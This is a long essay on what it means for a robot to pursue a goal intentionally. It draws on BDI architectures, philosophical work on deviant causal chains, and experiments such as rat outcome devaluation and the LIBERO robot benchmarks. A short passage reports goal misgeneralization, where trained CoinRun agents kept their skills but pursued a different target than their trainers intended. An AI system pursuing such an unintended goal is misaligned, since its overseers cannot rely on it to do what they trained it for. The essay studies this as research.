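Belief-desire-intention (BDI) architectures are computer programs that store beliefs, desires and intentions separately. Creel says that an early one, Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky's Procedural Reasoning System, was first used to detect faults on the Space Shuttle. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, intention is a basic notion, whereas Cohen and Levesque define it in terms of beliefs and goals.

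Suppose the planner runs on a simple BDI program. It is in cell 4 with its battery at 18%, the charger is in cell 7, and a parcel is waiting in cell 1. One cycle might go as follows:

1. The program reads the sensors and updates its beliefs about the robot's position, the battery and the parcel.
2. It generates options. A low battery makes charging an option, and the waiting parcel makes collecting it an option. These are its desires, and they can conflict.
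3. It removes any options that conflict with its current intentions. As it has none yet, it compares the options, chooses charging and stores it as an intention.
4. It looks for a plan to carry out this intention and finds one that consists of driving to cell 7, lining up with the charger and docking.
5. It carries out the next step of the plan and moves to cell 5.
6. It checks whether it has achieved the intention or now believes that it is impossible. As neither is the case, it keeps the intention and starts again.

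If someone asks for a delivery to cell 2 during the next cycle, the program removes that delivery from the options in step 3 because it conflicts with charging. This applies Bratman's idea that intentions exclude incompatible options. Step 4 deals with means, and step 6 approximates Cohen and Levesque's rule for dropping goals.

Keeping an intention also saves time. If choosing a destination takes 3 seconds and crossing a cell takes 1, a robot that chooses once crosses three cells in 6 seconds, while one that chooses again before every cell takes 12. But a robot that never reconsiders may keep driving to a broken charger. Cohen and Levesque describe the problem as finding a rational balance between an agent's beliefs, goals, actions and intentions.

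Creel says the logic was intended as a specification for designing agents, not as something for agents to reason with. A programmer can therefore satisfy parts of the specification with an ordinary list of intentions and a few rules for removing them. The program doesn't work through the formulas or inspect sets of possible futures.

### What the robot definition requires

Kim and colleagues require much less than any of these theories:

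| | Davidson's early view | Bratman | Cohen and Levesque | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desire | Yes | Not sufficient for intention | A chosen goal instead | A represented goal instead |
| Belief | About what the action will achieve | Belief in success not required | That the action is about to happen | No belief beyond representing the goal |
| Plan | No | Usually | Some course of action, when intending an outcome | No |
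| Commitment | No | Yes | Yes | Only staying on target |
| Consistency | No | Yes, if rational | Yes, among goals | No |

A goal-conditioned policy that represents its goal can satisfy the robot definition without storing a plan or a separate intention. The definition also does not require the robot to want to reach its destination in any further sense.

The definition is still stricter than some uses of the word "intention". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses it broadly to mean an impetus for action, so that it applies to both people and AI agents. In that sense, even the command that starts the wanderer's motors might count as an intention.

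Commitment is the hardest item to compare, because a robot can persist in two ways. It can return to its course after a kick, or it can keep its destination when another becomes more attractive. Kim and colleagues clearly require something like the first when they say that a robot must "stay targeted at the goal". Their example of a robot that keeps driving to a set location despite competing rewards involves the second, but they don't require it.

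### A goal without commitment

Suppose a robot scores every destination in its memory once a second and drives towards the highest-scoring one. It has a goal representation, since changing the destination entry makes it turn, at least until the next scoring. But its previous choice doesn't affect the next one. If the charger's score is 7.0 and the door's rises from 6.9 to 7.1, the robot immediately heads for the door, even if it is one cell from the charger. Does it ever intend to go to the charger?

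People can have intentions they give up very easily. Alonso describes someone who doodles in a coffee shop for no reason. She returns to her doodle if someone asks her the time, but stops when a pleasant neighbour comes in, as she would have for almost anything else. Alonso thinks the doodler intended to doodle all along. If she can have an intention that she gives up so easily, perhaps the robot can have one that lasts as long as its destination does.

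Research on unconscious goals also gives this side some support. Seebaß, Schmitz and Gollwitzer, in the *Introduction* to a volume on intentions and their limits, describe a guest at a party where she knows nobody. The music and clothes activate the goal of making friends, which she has pursued at other parties, though she is not aware of the goal and has not decided on it. She keeps talking to people, resumes after interruptions and stops once she has satisfied the goal. They say most psychologists agree that experiments have distinguished such behaviour from habit. This suggests that a goal can guide someone who never resolved to pursue it. It is weaker evidence about intention, because a goal may guide people without their intending to reach it.

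On Bratman's account, the robot's current destination looks more like its strongest desire than an intention. Neither the robot nor another robot can plan around its being at the charger at 3 p.m., because a small change in the scores may send it elsewhere at 2:59. Even the doodler goes back to her doodle after an interruption and stops only when she has a reason to, whereas the robot would return to the charger after being kicked only if the charger still had the highest score.

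The two sides may be talking about different things. While the charger has the highest score, the robot is steering towards it on purpose in the minimal sense that Kim and colleagues need. Saying that the robot also intends to charge later would be misleading, because no state in the robot settles what it will do later. Bratman allows for this combination when he says that the video-game player hits a target intentionally without intending to hit it. But he thinks the player intends something, such as to try, and it is doubtful that the robot has even that intention.

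A robot that switches destination every second and never gets anywhere also raises a problem for the robot definition. It always has a goal, but no goal lasts long enough for the robot to stay targeted at it. Kim and colleagues don't say how long a goal must last. Their definition may not have to require commitment in Bratman's sense, but it does seem to need a goal that lasts long enough for the robot to correct its course towards it.

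The original planner has the opposite problem. It keeps its destination until it arrives, but it stores only one destination and cannot compare it with anything else. Its persistence would meet Cohen and Levesque's standard on most trips. Bratman's theory requires more, because an agent's intention can resist reconsideration only if the agent is able to reconsider it.

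## Why reaching a goal by accident does not count

An accidental achievement is an outcome that matches a goal, although the robot's having that goal does not explain it in the right way. When the wanderer rolls into the charger, its battery fills as fast as the planner's would. Kim and colleagues would still give it no credit for intentional autonomy, and their reason amounts to a short argument:

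1. Intentional autonomy concerns what a robot contributes to its own behaviour through its goal.
2. When a robot reaches an outcome by accident, its goal does not explain the outcome.
3. An accidental outcome is therefore no evidence of intentional autonomy.

The first premise follows from the definition. Kim and colleagues describe intentional autonomy as determined within the robot, without direct reference to external factors, but whether a robot reaches a charger depends partly on things like locked doors and moved furniture. The second premise is obvious for a robot with no goal. It is harder to defend when the robot's goal helps cause the outcome, but through a bizarre chain of events. Much of the philosophical work on accidents is about such cases.

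If the argument is right, success and intentional autonomy can each occur without the other. The wanderer succeeds without having a goal. A planner stuck behind a locked door fails but still has its goal, and would use it to compute a new route if someone opened a window onto the corridor that the robot could fit through.

A robot can reach an outcome by accident whether it has no goal, has a different goal, or has that outcome as its goal.

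### No goal at all

Suppose ten rooms form a ring, with a door between each pair of neighbours, and the charger is five rooms from the robot. The planner needs five moves to reach it. The wanderer picks one of the two doors at random each time, so it often undoes its last move.

Let *T*(*k*) be the average number of moves the wanderer takes to reach the charger from *k* rooms away, counting clockwise. After one move, the wanderer is equally likely to be *k* − 1 or *k* + 1 rooms away, so *T*(*k*) = 1 + ½*T*(*k* − 1) + ½*T*(*k* + 1). At the charger, the average is zero, whether we count the distance as 0 or as a full circle of *n* rooms. The solution is *T*(*k*) = *k*(*n* − *k*), which gives 5 × 5 = 25 moves when the charger is five rooms away in the ring of ten.

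| Rooms to the charger | Planner's moves | Wanderer's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |

The wanderer is also certain to arrive eventually. From any room, it can reach the charger with at most five correct choices in a row, so its chance of going straight there is at least 1 in 32. The chance that it misses the charger for 100 batches of five moves is therefore at most (31/32)¹⁰⁰, about 4%, and shrinks towards zero as the robot keeps going.

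Both robots end up charging if an observer waits long enough, so checking only for that doesn't show whether a robot had a goal. The time taken is more informative. The planner always goes straight round to the charger in five moves. The wanderer does so in 1 run out of 16, because all five moves must be in the same direction and either direction will do. A single five-move trip is some evidence of a goal, and three in a row are strong evidence, since the wanderer would manage that only once in 4,096 attempts. So the argument's conclusion holds for outcomes that we already know to be accidental, but an observer who doesn't know how an outcome came about can reasonably count a quick arrival as evidence of a goal.

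Moving the charger shows the difference more directly. Suppose both robots have gone two rooms clockwise and the charger is three rooms ahead. Someone then carries the charger back to the room where the robots started. If the planner receives the new location, it turns round and arrives in two moves. The wanderer's average falls from 21 moves to 16, but only because the charger is closer, since the robot is as likely as before to choose either door.

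If nobody updates the planner, it drives to the old room and fails to reach its goal because the charger isn't there. The wanderer has no goal, but it still finds the charger eventually.

### Some other goal

Now suppose the planner's destination is room 6 because a parcel is waiting there. The charger happens to be in the same room, exactly where the robot has to stand to collect the parcel. The robot drives five rooms without a wrong turn, the charger's contacts close, and the robot starts charging.

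This robot represents its goal of reaching the parcel and moves towards it on purpose, but it charges by accident because the charger is in the same place. Its charging therefore doesn't show that it went there to charge. If someone moves the parcel to room 2 and leaves the charger where it is, the robot will go to room 2. Trained agents can be ambiguous in the same way when, throughout training, what they learned to pursue coincides with what their trainers wanted.

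An outcome may also be accidental for the robot and deliberate for someone else. A building manager might install the charger at the parcel shelf so that robots charge while loading. Charging there is then part of the manager's plan, but it still has nothing to do with the robot's goal.

### The right goal, reached by luck

A robot can reach its goal by accident when two errors cancel out. Suppose a robot plans a route to its charger, but its map puts the charger in room 6 when it is in room 7. Its wheel counter is also faulty, so it goes one room too far, stops in room 7 and docks. The robot had the goal of charging, and that goal set it moving, but it reached the charger only because the second error offset the first.

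Nothing in that trip interfered with the link between the goal and the wheels. But in a deviant causal chain, an intention causes the intended outcome in a way that makes the outcome accidental. Davidson's example is a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused his grip to loosen and gave him a reason to loosen it, but he didn't let go intentionally.

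Roderick Chisholm described a nephew who wants to kill his uncle for an inheritance. The idea agitates him so much that he drives recklessly and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In another well-known case, which Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a man tries to shoot someone and misses, but the shot startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death.

Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* uses John Bishop's distinction between basic and non-basic deviance to separate these cases. In basic deviance, things go wrong between the agent's state of mind and the first thing he does, so there is no action, as with the climber. In non-basic deviance, the agent does something intentionally and things go wrong afterwards, as with the gunman, who meant to pull the trigger.

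The two kinds of case differ in whether the causal chain goes astray before or after the person has acted, not in whether it does so inside or outside the body. Keil cites Stoecker's example of a man who tries to cure his nausea with an injection. The substance is useless, but he hurts himself so badly with the needle that he vomits and feels better. The chain goes astray inside his body, but only after he has acted, so this case is the same kind as the example with the pigs.

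The climber's problem can also arise in a robot. Suppose a robot arm is holding a block over a bin. Its program stores the goal "block released" and begins to work out when to open the gripper. This computation causes a surge of current, which leaks along a shared power line into the gripper's motor and makes the gripper open. The block drops into the bin before the program has sent any command.

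The robot did not release the block on purpose, just as the climber did not let go on purpose, even though the robot's goal caused the outcome and the outcome matched that goal. Davidson said that the causes of an intentional action must produce it "in the right way", and philosophers have been trying to specify that way ever since.

### Matching the plan

One proposal is that an agent reaches a goal intentionally only if the outcome comes about as the agent planned. Jerome Shaffer applied this to the nephew who killed his uncle by accident. Killing the uncle requires some means, and the nephew did not intentionally use any means of killing him, so he did not kill him intentionally.

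Alfred Mele and Paul Moser developed a much more detailed version in 1994. Their definition requires the agent to follow a plan contained in her intention. What happens must not differ significantly from what her evidence led her to expect, unless her success shows a reliable skill. Her method must also be reliable in the circumstances, and that reliability must depend on her having reliable control over whether she succeeds.

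The gripper robot's actions are unusually easy to compare with its plan because we can read the plan directly, which we cannot do with a person. The plan contains the steps "send open command", "gripper opens" and "block falls", and anyone could see from a log of the robot's actions that it skipped the first step.

Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues that adding details to a plan only leads to new examples of accidental success. Suppose the gunman planned for a bullet to hit his victim in the chest. It does, but the victim is wearing a bulletproof vest and dies by falling on a knife. We could add to the plan that the bullet itself must kill, but someone could then invent another case, and so on until the plan contained more detail than anyone ever has in mind. Di Nucci also objects that adding details changes the example, since the gunman originally intended only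 to kill.

The complaint is weaker for a robot whose plan is already in its memory, because an engineer can read the plan instead of adding to it. But even a robot's plan leaves out some details, which might include how fast the gripper's fingers open or how the block turns as it falls. Keil compares plans to novels, which leave some questions unanswered. If Flaubert never says whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, there is no fact about it, whereas every real person either has one or doesn't. Since the world always contains more detail than the plan, nearly every successful action includes something that its plan left out. The gunman had no expectation about pigs, so the stampede did not contradict one.

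An outcome can match the plan exactly and still be an accident. Di Nucci imagines that Ian fires at Jen and the bullet follows exactly the path he planned, but only because an invisible superhero grabs it halfway and guides it in. Di Nucci thinks that Ian didn't kill Jen. Similarly, if a planner's steering failed, a hidden operator could take over and drive it along the route it had computed, so that every position in the log would match the plan. The taxonomy gives a second reason for withholding credit here, because an operator's involvement at runtime also lowers the robot's operational autonomy.

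Mele and Moser's requirement of reliable control might exclude the superhero. Di Nucci would reply that an action then counts as intentional because of the agent's control, and that having the right causes and the right plan was never enough.

### Keeping the cause close to the movement

Another proposal forbids anything from coming between the intention and the movement. Myles Brand held that the mental cause must directly produce the beginning of the bodily process, which would exclude the climber's nervousness. Keil objects that this excludes too much, since people often act intentionally despite a gap between deciding and moving. The requirement would work even less well for robots, because in most of them a command passes through several circuits before a motor turns, and nobody thinks this makes every movement accidental.

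John Searle required the intention to remain effective throughout the action. Keil points out that a gunman can't keep his intention effective after the bullet has left the gun. Likewise, a robot arm that throws blocks into a bin may hit it 99 times in 100 because it aims well, but it can't correct a block's path after letting go.

A third suggestion, from Alvin Goldman, is that philosophers could say that desires and beliefs cause action in their characteristic way and let neurophysiologists find out what that way is. Keil replies that nature has no right or wrong ways of causing things. He compares deviant chains to the side effects of a medicine, which differ from its main effect only in being unwanted. Someone would have to tell physiologists which chains were deviant before they could look for anything those chains had in common.

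An engineer can partly answer this for a robot by checking its wiring diagram. The diagram shows which connection is supposed to carry commands to the gripper, so the engineer can identify the leak as a fault. Mele imagined agents whose motor systems shut down whenever anything interferes with the normal process of guidance. He left open whether people are like this, but an engineer could build such a gripper by adding a lock that engages if the motor receives current without a command. The surge would then not move the block.

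A robot's wiring diagram can help identify basic deviance, where the process goes wrong inside the agent, but not non-basic deviance, where the agent reaches its goal through a lucky event outside it, such as a bounce off a wall. Keil thinks, against the usual opinion, that non-basic deviance is the harder problem, because everything inside the agent may have worked normally. The diagram also doesn't fully settle what counts as the robot's own steering. If a repairer connected the gripper through the wrong socket and it obeyed every command for years, its movements would not all be accidents just because the diagram showed a different socket.

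### Guidance

Di Nucci prefers Harry Frankfurt's 1978 view, which doesn't depend on how a movement began. According to Frankfurt, a movement is an action if it is under the person's guidance while it happens. Guidance means being ready to make corrections, and able to make them more or less effectively, if something interferes. The corrections needn't occur. A driver coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but the car is still under his guidance because he would intervene if it began to drift.

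This explains the climber's case well, because he could not tighten his grip once it began to fail. Similarly, if nothing in the robot arm would have detected that the gripper had opened at the wrong moment and closed it again, the arm was not guiding the release.

It also gives a sensible answer where comparison with a plan might not. Suppose a cleaner's trolley bumps the planner and pushes it the last half metre to the charger. If the planner was tracking its position and would have driven back after a push in the wrong direction, then, like the coasting driver, it reached the charger under its own guidance, with some help. If the trolley had lifted the planner's wheels off the floor, the planner could not have corrected its course, and docking would have been luck.

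Frankfurt's account resembles the feedback that orients a robot towards a goal, so the light-follower also has a kind of guidance. But Frankfurt distinguishes movements guided by the agent from movements guided by a mechanism that we can't identify with the agent. For example, a protective circuit might open the gripper whenever its motor overheats, and correct for any resistance on the way. For intentional autonomy, we can ask whether these corrections use the representation of the goal, without deciding whether the circuit can be identified with the robot. They don't use it, because the circuit responds to temperature and would open the gripper whatever the robot's goal was.

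Bishop insisted that a causal theory cannot use the word "control" without explaining it, because controlling something already sounds like an action. Di Nucci tries to avoid this circularity by treating guidance as a readiness to act rather than something the agent does. With a robot, engineers can say what the readiness consists of: a sensor that measures the error, a stored target to compare it with, and a motor strong enough to reduce the error.

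The guidance account has trouble with actions whose outcome comes after the agent has let go. A robot arm can't correct a block it has thrown, but its usual hit is hardly an accident. One could say that the arm guides the throw until release and that its aim accounts for the rest. The account then needs to explain why good aim connects the arm to the hit, when stampeding pigs don't connect a gunman to his victim's death in the case where his shot misses but startles the pigs into trampling the victim.

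Di Nucci considers whether a gunman kills intentionally if he actually plans to kill his victim by startling the pigs, which he can't control. Di Nucci argues that there are limits on what people can rationally intend, and compares the gunman to a beginner at golf who hits a hole-in-one. If the gunman thinks the pigs probably won't kill the victim, he intends only the attempt, not the death. This argument would not work for someone who had trained the pigs and had good reason to expect them to charge.

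### Would a different goal have made a difference?

Bishop and Christopher Peacocke examined how behaviour depends on the content of an intention. Bishop's version requires that if the agent had intended something different, its behaviour would have been different in a corresponding way. The gripper fails this test because if the stored goal had been "hold the block tighter", the program would still have started computing, the surge would have come, and the gripper would have opened.

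This applies the editing test to a single outcome rather than to the robot in general. A robot that passes the general test on every ordinary day can still fail the specific one during the surge.

Markus Schlosser similarly explained that the climber's intention loosened his grip, but not because of what he intended, since it worked through nervousness, which isn't about anything. Torbjörn Tännsjö objected that ordinary actions contain such steps too. Kicking a ball involves many small leg movements that the person never thought about. A working gripper also has such a step, since the current in its motor isn't about the block. The working gripper is different because changing the goal changes the current, and with it the direction in which the fingers move.

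Suppose that different goals produced different surges, so that "release" opened the gripper and "hold tighter" closed it. This would be a remarkable coincidence if it happened once, but if it happened reliably, the leak would be a way of sending commands to the gripper, though a badly designed one, and there would be no good reason to call its results accidental.

The hidden operator is a harder case for this test. If the operator always carried out whatever the robot had planned, the outcome would depend on the robot's goal, but only through the operator's decisions. To exclude this case, we have to add the requirement that the goal affects the outcome through the robot's own steering.

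Keil's reservation is instead that Davidson wanted to define intentional action using only the attitudes that cause a movement, and facts about what would have happened otherwise go beyond those attitudes. Löhrer (2006), in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, finds a stalemate in the wider debate. He argues that those who explain action by its causes have no causal account of deviance, while those who explain it by its purpose have difficulty with counterfactual situations.

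Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way. He thought that conditions strict enough to exclude every deviant chain would amount to exact laws connecting mind and behaviour, and no such laws exist, in his view. Keil agrees. But someone studying one robot doesn't need a law that covers every possible agent. An engineer can often restore the robot to its state before the surge, change the goal and run it again. This test and a check that the robot's own steering made the difference together settle most of the cases above, though those involving a helpful trolley or a lucky bounce can still be disputed.

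### What people ordinarily call intentional

*People's Folk Theory of Behavior* (Malle, 1997) summarises experiments by Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe on how people without philosophical training use the idea of intentional action. Participants agreed closely about which of 20 described behaviours were intentional, whether or not they had received a definition. When asked what it means to do something intentionally, people reliably mentioned four things: a desire for an outcome, a belief that the behaviour leads to it, an intention to perform the behaviour, and awareness of performing it.

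People left skill out of their definitions of intentional action, but their judgements of particular cases depended on it. In another study, participants agreed that a man had intentionally made a penny land on heads only if they had enough evidence that he had acquired the skill. They could accept that he intended to get heads but deny that he got heads intentionally. Malle concludes that an intention requires desire and belief, and that acting intentionally also requires the skill to carry out the intention.

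Judgements about luck vary with how one describes the outcome. Malle, in *The Moral Dimension of Intentionality Judgments*, tested Knobe's story about Jake, who either hits a bull's-eye to win a contest or shoots his aunt for her money. In the lucky version, his hand slips and the bullet bounces off a post before it hits. The table shows how many students in each group said he did it intentionally.

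| What Jake did | Lucky shot | Skilled shot |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the bull's-eye | 30% | 90% |
| Hit his aunt's heart | 49% | 95% |
| Shot his aunt | 84% | 90% |
| Killed his aunt | 100% | 100% |

Knobe had suggested that people overlook a lack of skill when an act is immoral. Malle's figures partly support another explanation, which is that there are many ways to kill someone but only one way to hit a bull's-eye, so a wild shot can still fit a broad intention to kill. When people were asked about the heart, luck mattered almost as much as it did in the contest. However, the groups for "shot" and "killed" had only about 40 people each, and the words also differ in how strongly they suggest wrongdoing.

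In *Luck and intentional action*, Quillien doubts that skill is essential to acting intentionally. In experiments by Ericson and colleagues, a person who wanted a pink gumball got one from a machine that dispensed gumballs at random. Participants judged this more intentional when the machine contained a higher proportion of pink gumballs, although working it took no more skill. They also judged it more intentional when the person could have chosen a machine with mostly grey gumballs.

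Quillien proposes that people judge whether an outcome was intentional by how strongly a person's desire caused it. A desire is a strong cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, and would still have happened with it in slightly different circumstances. A lucky marksman's desire fails the second condition, because the bullet would have gone elsewhere if his hand had slipped slightly differently. In a correlational analysis with 198 participants, ratings of whether the marksman's desire caused the hit predicted ratings of intentionality better than ratings of his know-how did, though both were predictive.

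Reliability alone doesn't seem to be enough to make an outcome intentional. In one experiment, a game-show contestant pressed a button that was supposed to open one of ten doors at random. Someone had secretly fixed it so that it always opened door three, the one with the prize. Participants denied that the contestant opened door three intentionally. Yet in another experiment, most said that a bowler intentionally knocked down pins that he wrongly believed were made of stone. Quillien tentatively suggests that people treat the rigged button as abnormal and imagine how the game would have gone without the rigging.

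None of these experiments was about robots, and a technical definition need not follow ordinary usage. But the experiments show how far Kim and colleagues' definition departs from ordinary usage by requiring neither awareness nor any skill beyond staying targeted at the goal.

### Whether the definition excludes lucky success

The requirement of an internal representation excludes the wanderer, which has none. Under this requirement, we also can't credit the parcel robot with the goal of charging, since it represents the parcel instead. But the requirement does not exclude the gripper robot, which had an intact representation of the released block when the surge came. Cohen and Levesque's extra condition, that the agent believe it is about to act, might not exclude the gripper robot either, if its program had already predicted that it would open the gripper at that moment.

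The gripper robot knew its goal but reached it by accident, like the man who took a wrong turn and still arrived at the station.

A definition of intentional action has to classify each thing an agent does as intentional or not, so failing to exclude such a case would be a serious fault. Intentional autonomy, however, is a property of the robot while it is running. Just before the surge, the arm had a goal and was ready to use it to control the gripper. A stray current doesn't take away from that or add to it, just as a locked door doesn't take away the planner's goal. Someone assessing the robot can ignore the lucky release and look at how the robot behaves the rest of the time.

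The case would be different if surges caused everything the arm did. Suppose an arm stores one goal after another, and its joints move only because storing the goals leaks current, which happens to produce the right results. The stored goals would cause the arm's movements without steering them, just as a map guides nothing if it is carried by a wandering robot but not connected to its wheels. The definition already excludes this arm if it requires the representation to keep the robot on target.

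A separate condition is needed only to judge particular outcomes, such as whether the robot put this block in this bin on purpose. An investigator asking why a robot dropped something on someone's foot would need that condition, and could start by checking whether the robot would have kept its gripper closed if it had a different goal.

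## Experiments that separate pursuing a goal from merely reaching it

The robot that charged while collecting a parcel looked just like a robot that had gone there to charge. Moving the parcel to another room would have told them apart. Experiments on animals and trained machines use the same design. The experimenter separates the supposed goal from something that has always accompanied success, such as a habit, a fixed position or a memorised movement, and watches which one the behaviour follows.

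The editing test changes a goal stored inside a machine. Most of the experiments below change the surroundings or the instructions instead, so they also work on animals and on networks in which nobody knows where a goal might be stored.

### Rats and the food that made them ill

A hungry rat may press a lever to get food, or it may press out of habit because food has followed pressing so often that the sight of the lever now triggers the movement. As long as the rat likes the food, both explanations predict the same behaviour.

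In 1981, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson separated them by making the food unpleasant, a method called outcome devaluation. Their procedure had three stages:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet. They also received another kind of pellet from time to time, whatever they did.
2. The experimenters paired one of the two foods with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, until the rats refused to eat it. For some rats this was the food they had worked for, and for others it was the free food.
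3. The rats could press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced any food.

Rats that had come to dislike the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than rats that had come to dislike the free food. Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill.

Leaving out the food in the last stage was essential. If pressing had still delivered pellets, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something nasty, which would have weakened even a habit. Without pellets, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now bad.

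The amount of training also mattered. Adams reported in 1982 that devaluation made rats press less if they had earned about 100 pellets, but not if they had earned 500. The extra training seemed to have turned pressing from an action aimed at food into a habit, although later experiments have not always reproduced this change. If the result is right, an animal can make the same movement and get the same outcome for different reasons at different times.

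Outcome devaluation requires more of an agent than Kim and colleagues do. Suppose someone rewires the charger to drain batteries and gives the planner this information. The original planner stores one destination and gives it no value, so it would drive to the charger anyway. It would fail the test used on rats, even though a goal representation steers it. A planner that chose the charger because the robot's battery was low could pass, since it could work out that going there would no longer help.

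### The agents that ran past the coin

Lauro Langosco and colleagues used the same design on trained software in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). One of their examples was CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the right end, and the agents learned to get it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still got past the obstacles but often ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

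This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its trainers wanted. It matters that the agents kept their abilities, because an agent that fell into the first pit would have shown only that it couldn't cope with the new levels.

In training, "collect the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" had produced the same behaviour in the agents, so the reward did not favour learning one over the other. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) contrasts these agents with one trained with coins in a range of positions, which went for the coin wherever it was.

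### Robot arms that reach for missing objects

The vision-language-action models that control some recent robots raise the same problem. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and many models succeed in over 90% of attempts. But the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except that the objects start in very slightly different places. A robot arm could therefore succeed either by aiming for the outcome or by repeating a movement from training.

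In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the tasks enough to tell these apart. They tested the models OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5, with 50 attempts at each task. The table gives the averages from their *LIBERO PRO Webpage* for ten tasks in which the arm has to put a black bowl on a plate. The bowl starts in a different place in each task, such as on the stove or next to a box of cookies.

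| Model | Unchanged | Objects look different | Objects moved | Instruction reworded | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 98% | 97% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| π0 | 97% | 95% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 98% | 97% | 20% | 97% | 1% |

The models performed almost as well when the objects had a new colour or size, or when the instruction was reworded. But these changes can't show whether an arm is pursuing the goal or repeating its old movement, because the old movement will also succeed if the bowl is still in its old place. Moving the objects or changing the task can show this, and in those tests two of the three models failed in all 500 attempts. The changed tasks used only actions and objects from the training set, so only the combination was new.

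The 20% average for π0.5 is misleading. After the objects moved, it succeeded in 98% of attempts when the bowl started on a small dish and 90% when it started on a cabinet, but only 12% on one other task and at most 2% on each of the remaining seven. A clumsy robot that was aiming for the bowl would probably have failed more evenly across tasks. Perhaps the old movement still happened to work in the two successful tasks.

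The paths a robot arm follows are better evidence of what it was doing than failure alone. Zhou and colleagues replaced the target with an unrelated object, moved it, removed it, or filled the instruction with nonsense. In their examples, the arm followed nearly the same path every time and closed its gripper where the object used to be. When they put alphabet soup where the salad dressing had been, the arm picked up the soup.

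Zhou and colleagues conclude that the high scores on LIBERO mostly reflect memorisation. These paths fit that conclusion well, but the models can't be ignoring their instructions everywhere. In another group of LIBERO tasks, which includes turning on the stove, opening a drawer and putting a bowl on a plate, every task starts from the same table, so only the instruction identifies which one to do. OpenVLA succeeds in 98% of attempts at these tasks, but in 0% when the instruction calls for a new task. It may be using the instruction to select a stored movement, like the machine with a switch between two driving routines, and not as a description of an outcome to bring about.

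### Blank instructions and swapped targets

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models and varied seven things, including the camera's position, the lighting and the arm's starting pose. These are the success rates for three of the models under four of the changes:

| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Instruction rewritten | Objects added or moved |
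|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 77.1% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 70.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 34.3% |

Changing the arm's starting pose tests plasticity. The light-follower passes such a test with two sensors and some wiring, while π0's score drops from 94.2% to 6.6%. This suggests that some models with excellent scores are only weakly oriented towards the outcomes they reach. The camera results are harder to interpret, because a robot that aims for a bowl will also fail if it can't work out where the bowl is from a new angle.

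π0 succeeded in 70.4% of attempts with objects added or moved, but in *LIBERO-PRO* it never succeeded at the bowl tasks once the objects had moved. Part of the explanation is that the 70.4% combines two changes. Adding unrelated objects barely affected π0, whereas moving the target lowered its success considerably. The two teams also moved objects in different ways. Zhou and colleagues put them in new regions of the scene, while Fei and colleagues made random changes to the target's position and angle.

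Rewriting the instructions affected the models less than most other changes did, so Fei and colleagues tested whether the models were using the instructions at all. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate stayed about the same on tasks that involve picking up a particular object and fell substantially only on long, multi-step tasks. The model could presumably identify the task from the scene alone.

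They then changed which object the robot had to pick up. For example, "pick up the alphabet soup" became "pick up the tomato sauce", with both on the table. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the soup as before. This is better evidence than the failures with a moved camera, because the arm could still find and approach an object. Like the CoinRun agents, it was still capable but went for the wrong thing.

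The models do rely on camera images rather than simply replaying recorded movements, even if they don't use the images to find the object that the instruction names. When Fei and colleagues replaced all the images with black ones, success fell to nearly zero. When they blacked out only the camera overlooking the table and left the one on the arm's wrist working, three models succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. However, an entirely black view is unlike anything in training, so it may have disrupted the models for that reason alone.

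### Newer models

More varied training helps robot arms, as it helped in CoinRun. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with varied scenes, and its success rate on the whole *LIBERO-Plus* benchmark rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% in tests where the camera was moved, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% in tests where the arm started in a different pose.

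*ΔWAM* (2026) reported 87.8% on the same benchmark, 2.1 points above π0.5. Its model scored 96.2% when the arm started in a different pose, which had been one of the worst weaknesses a year earlier. Changes of camera angle and large rearrangements of the objects remained difficult. The model also scored 91.2% with rewritten instructions, but that doesn't show that it follows them, because they describe the same task and a model that never used the instructions could score well too.

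The changed tasks in *LIBERO-PRO* are more revealing. Wizwand's *Robotic Manipulation on LIBERO-Pro (test)*, a web page compiling published scores, lists a model called PRTS in April 2026 with 24.3% on moved objects and 31.5% on changed tasks. It lists π0.5 with 20.8% and 0.8%, which match the averages of Zhou and colleagues' results. This is weak evidence, because the page doesn't explain how each team trained and tested its model. But if the 31.5% is right, the instruction sometimes leads PRTS to an outcome it wasn't trained to produce, which it couldn't reach by repeating the old task.

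*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) compares each model's success after a change with its success on unchanged tasks, because a weak model can score low after a change without having lost much. A drop from 98% to 20% suggests that success depended heavily on whatever the tester changed, while a drop from 25% to 20% suggests very little dependence.

### A language model in a maze

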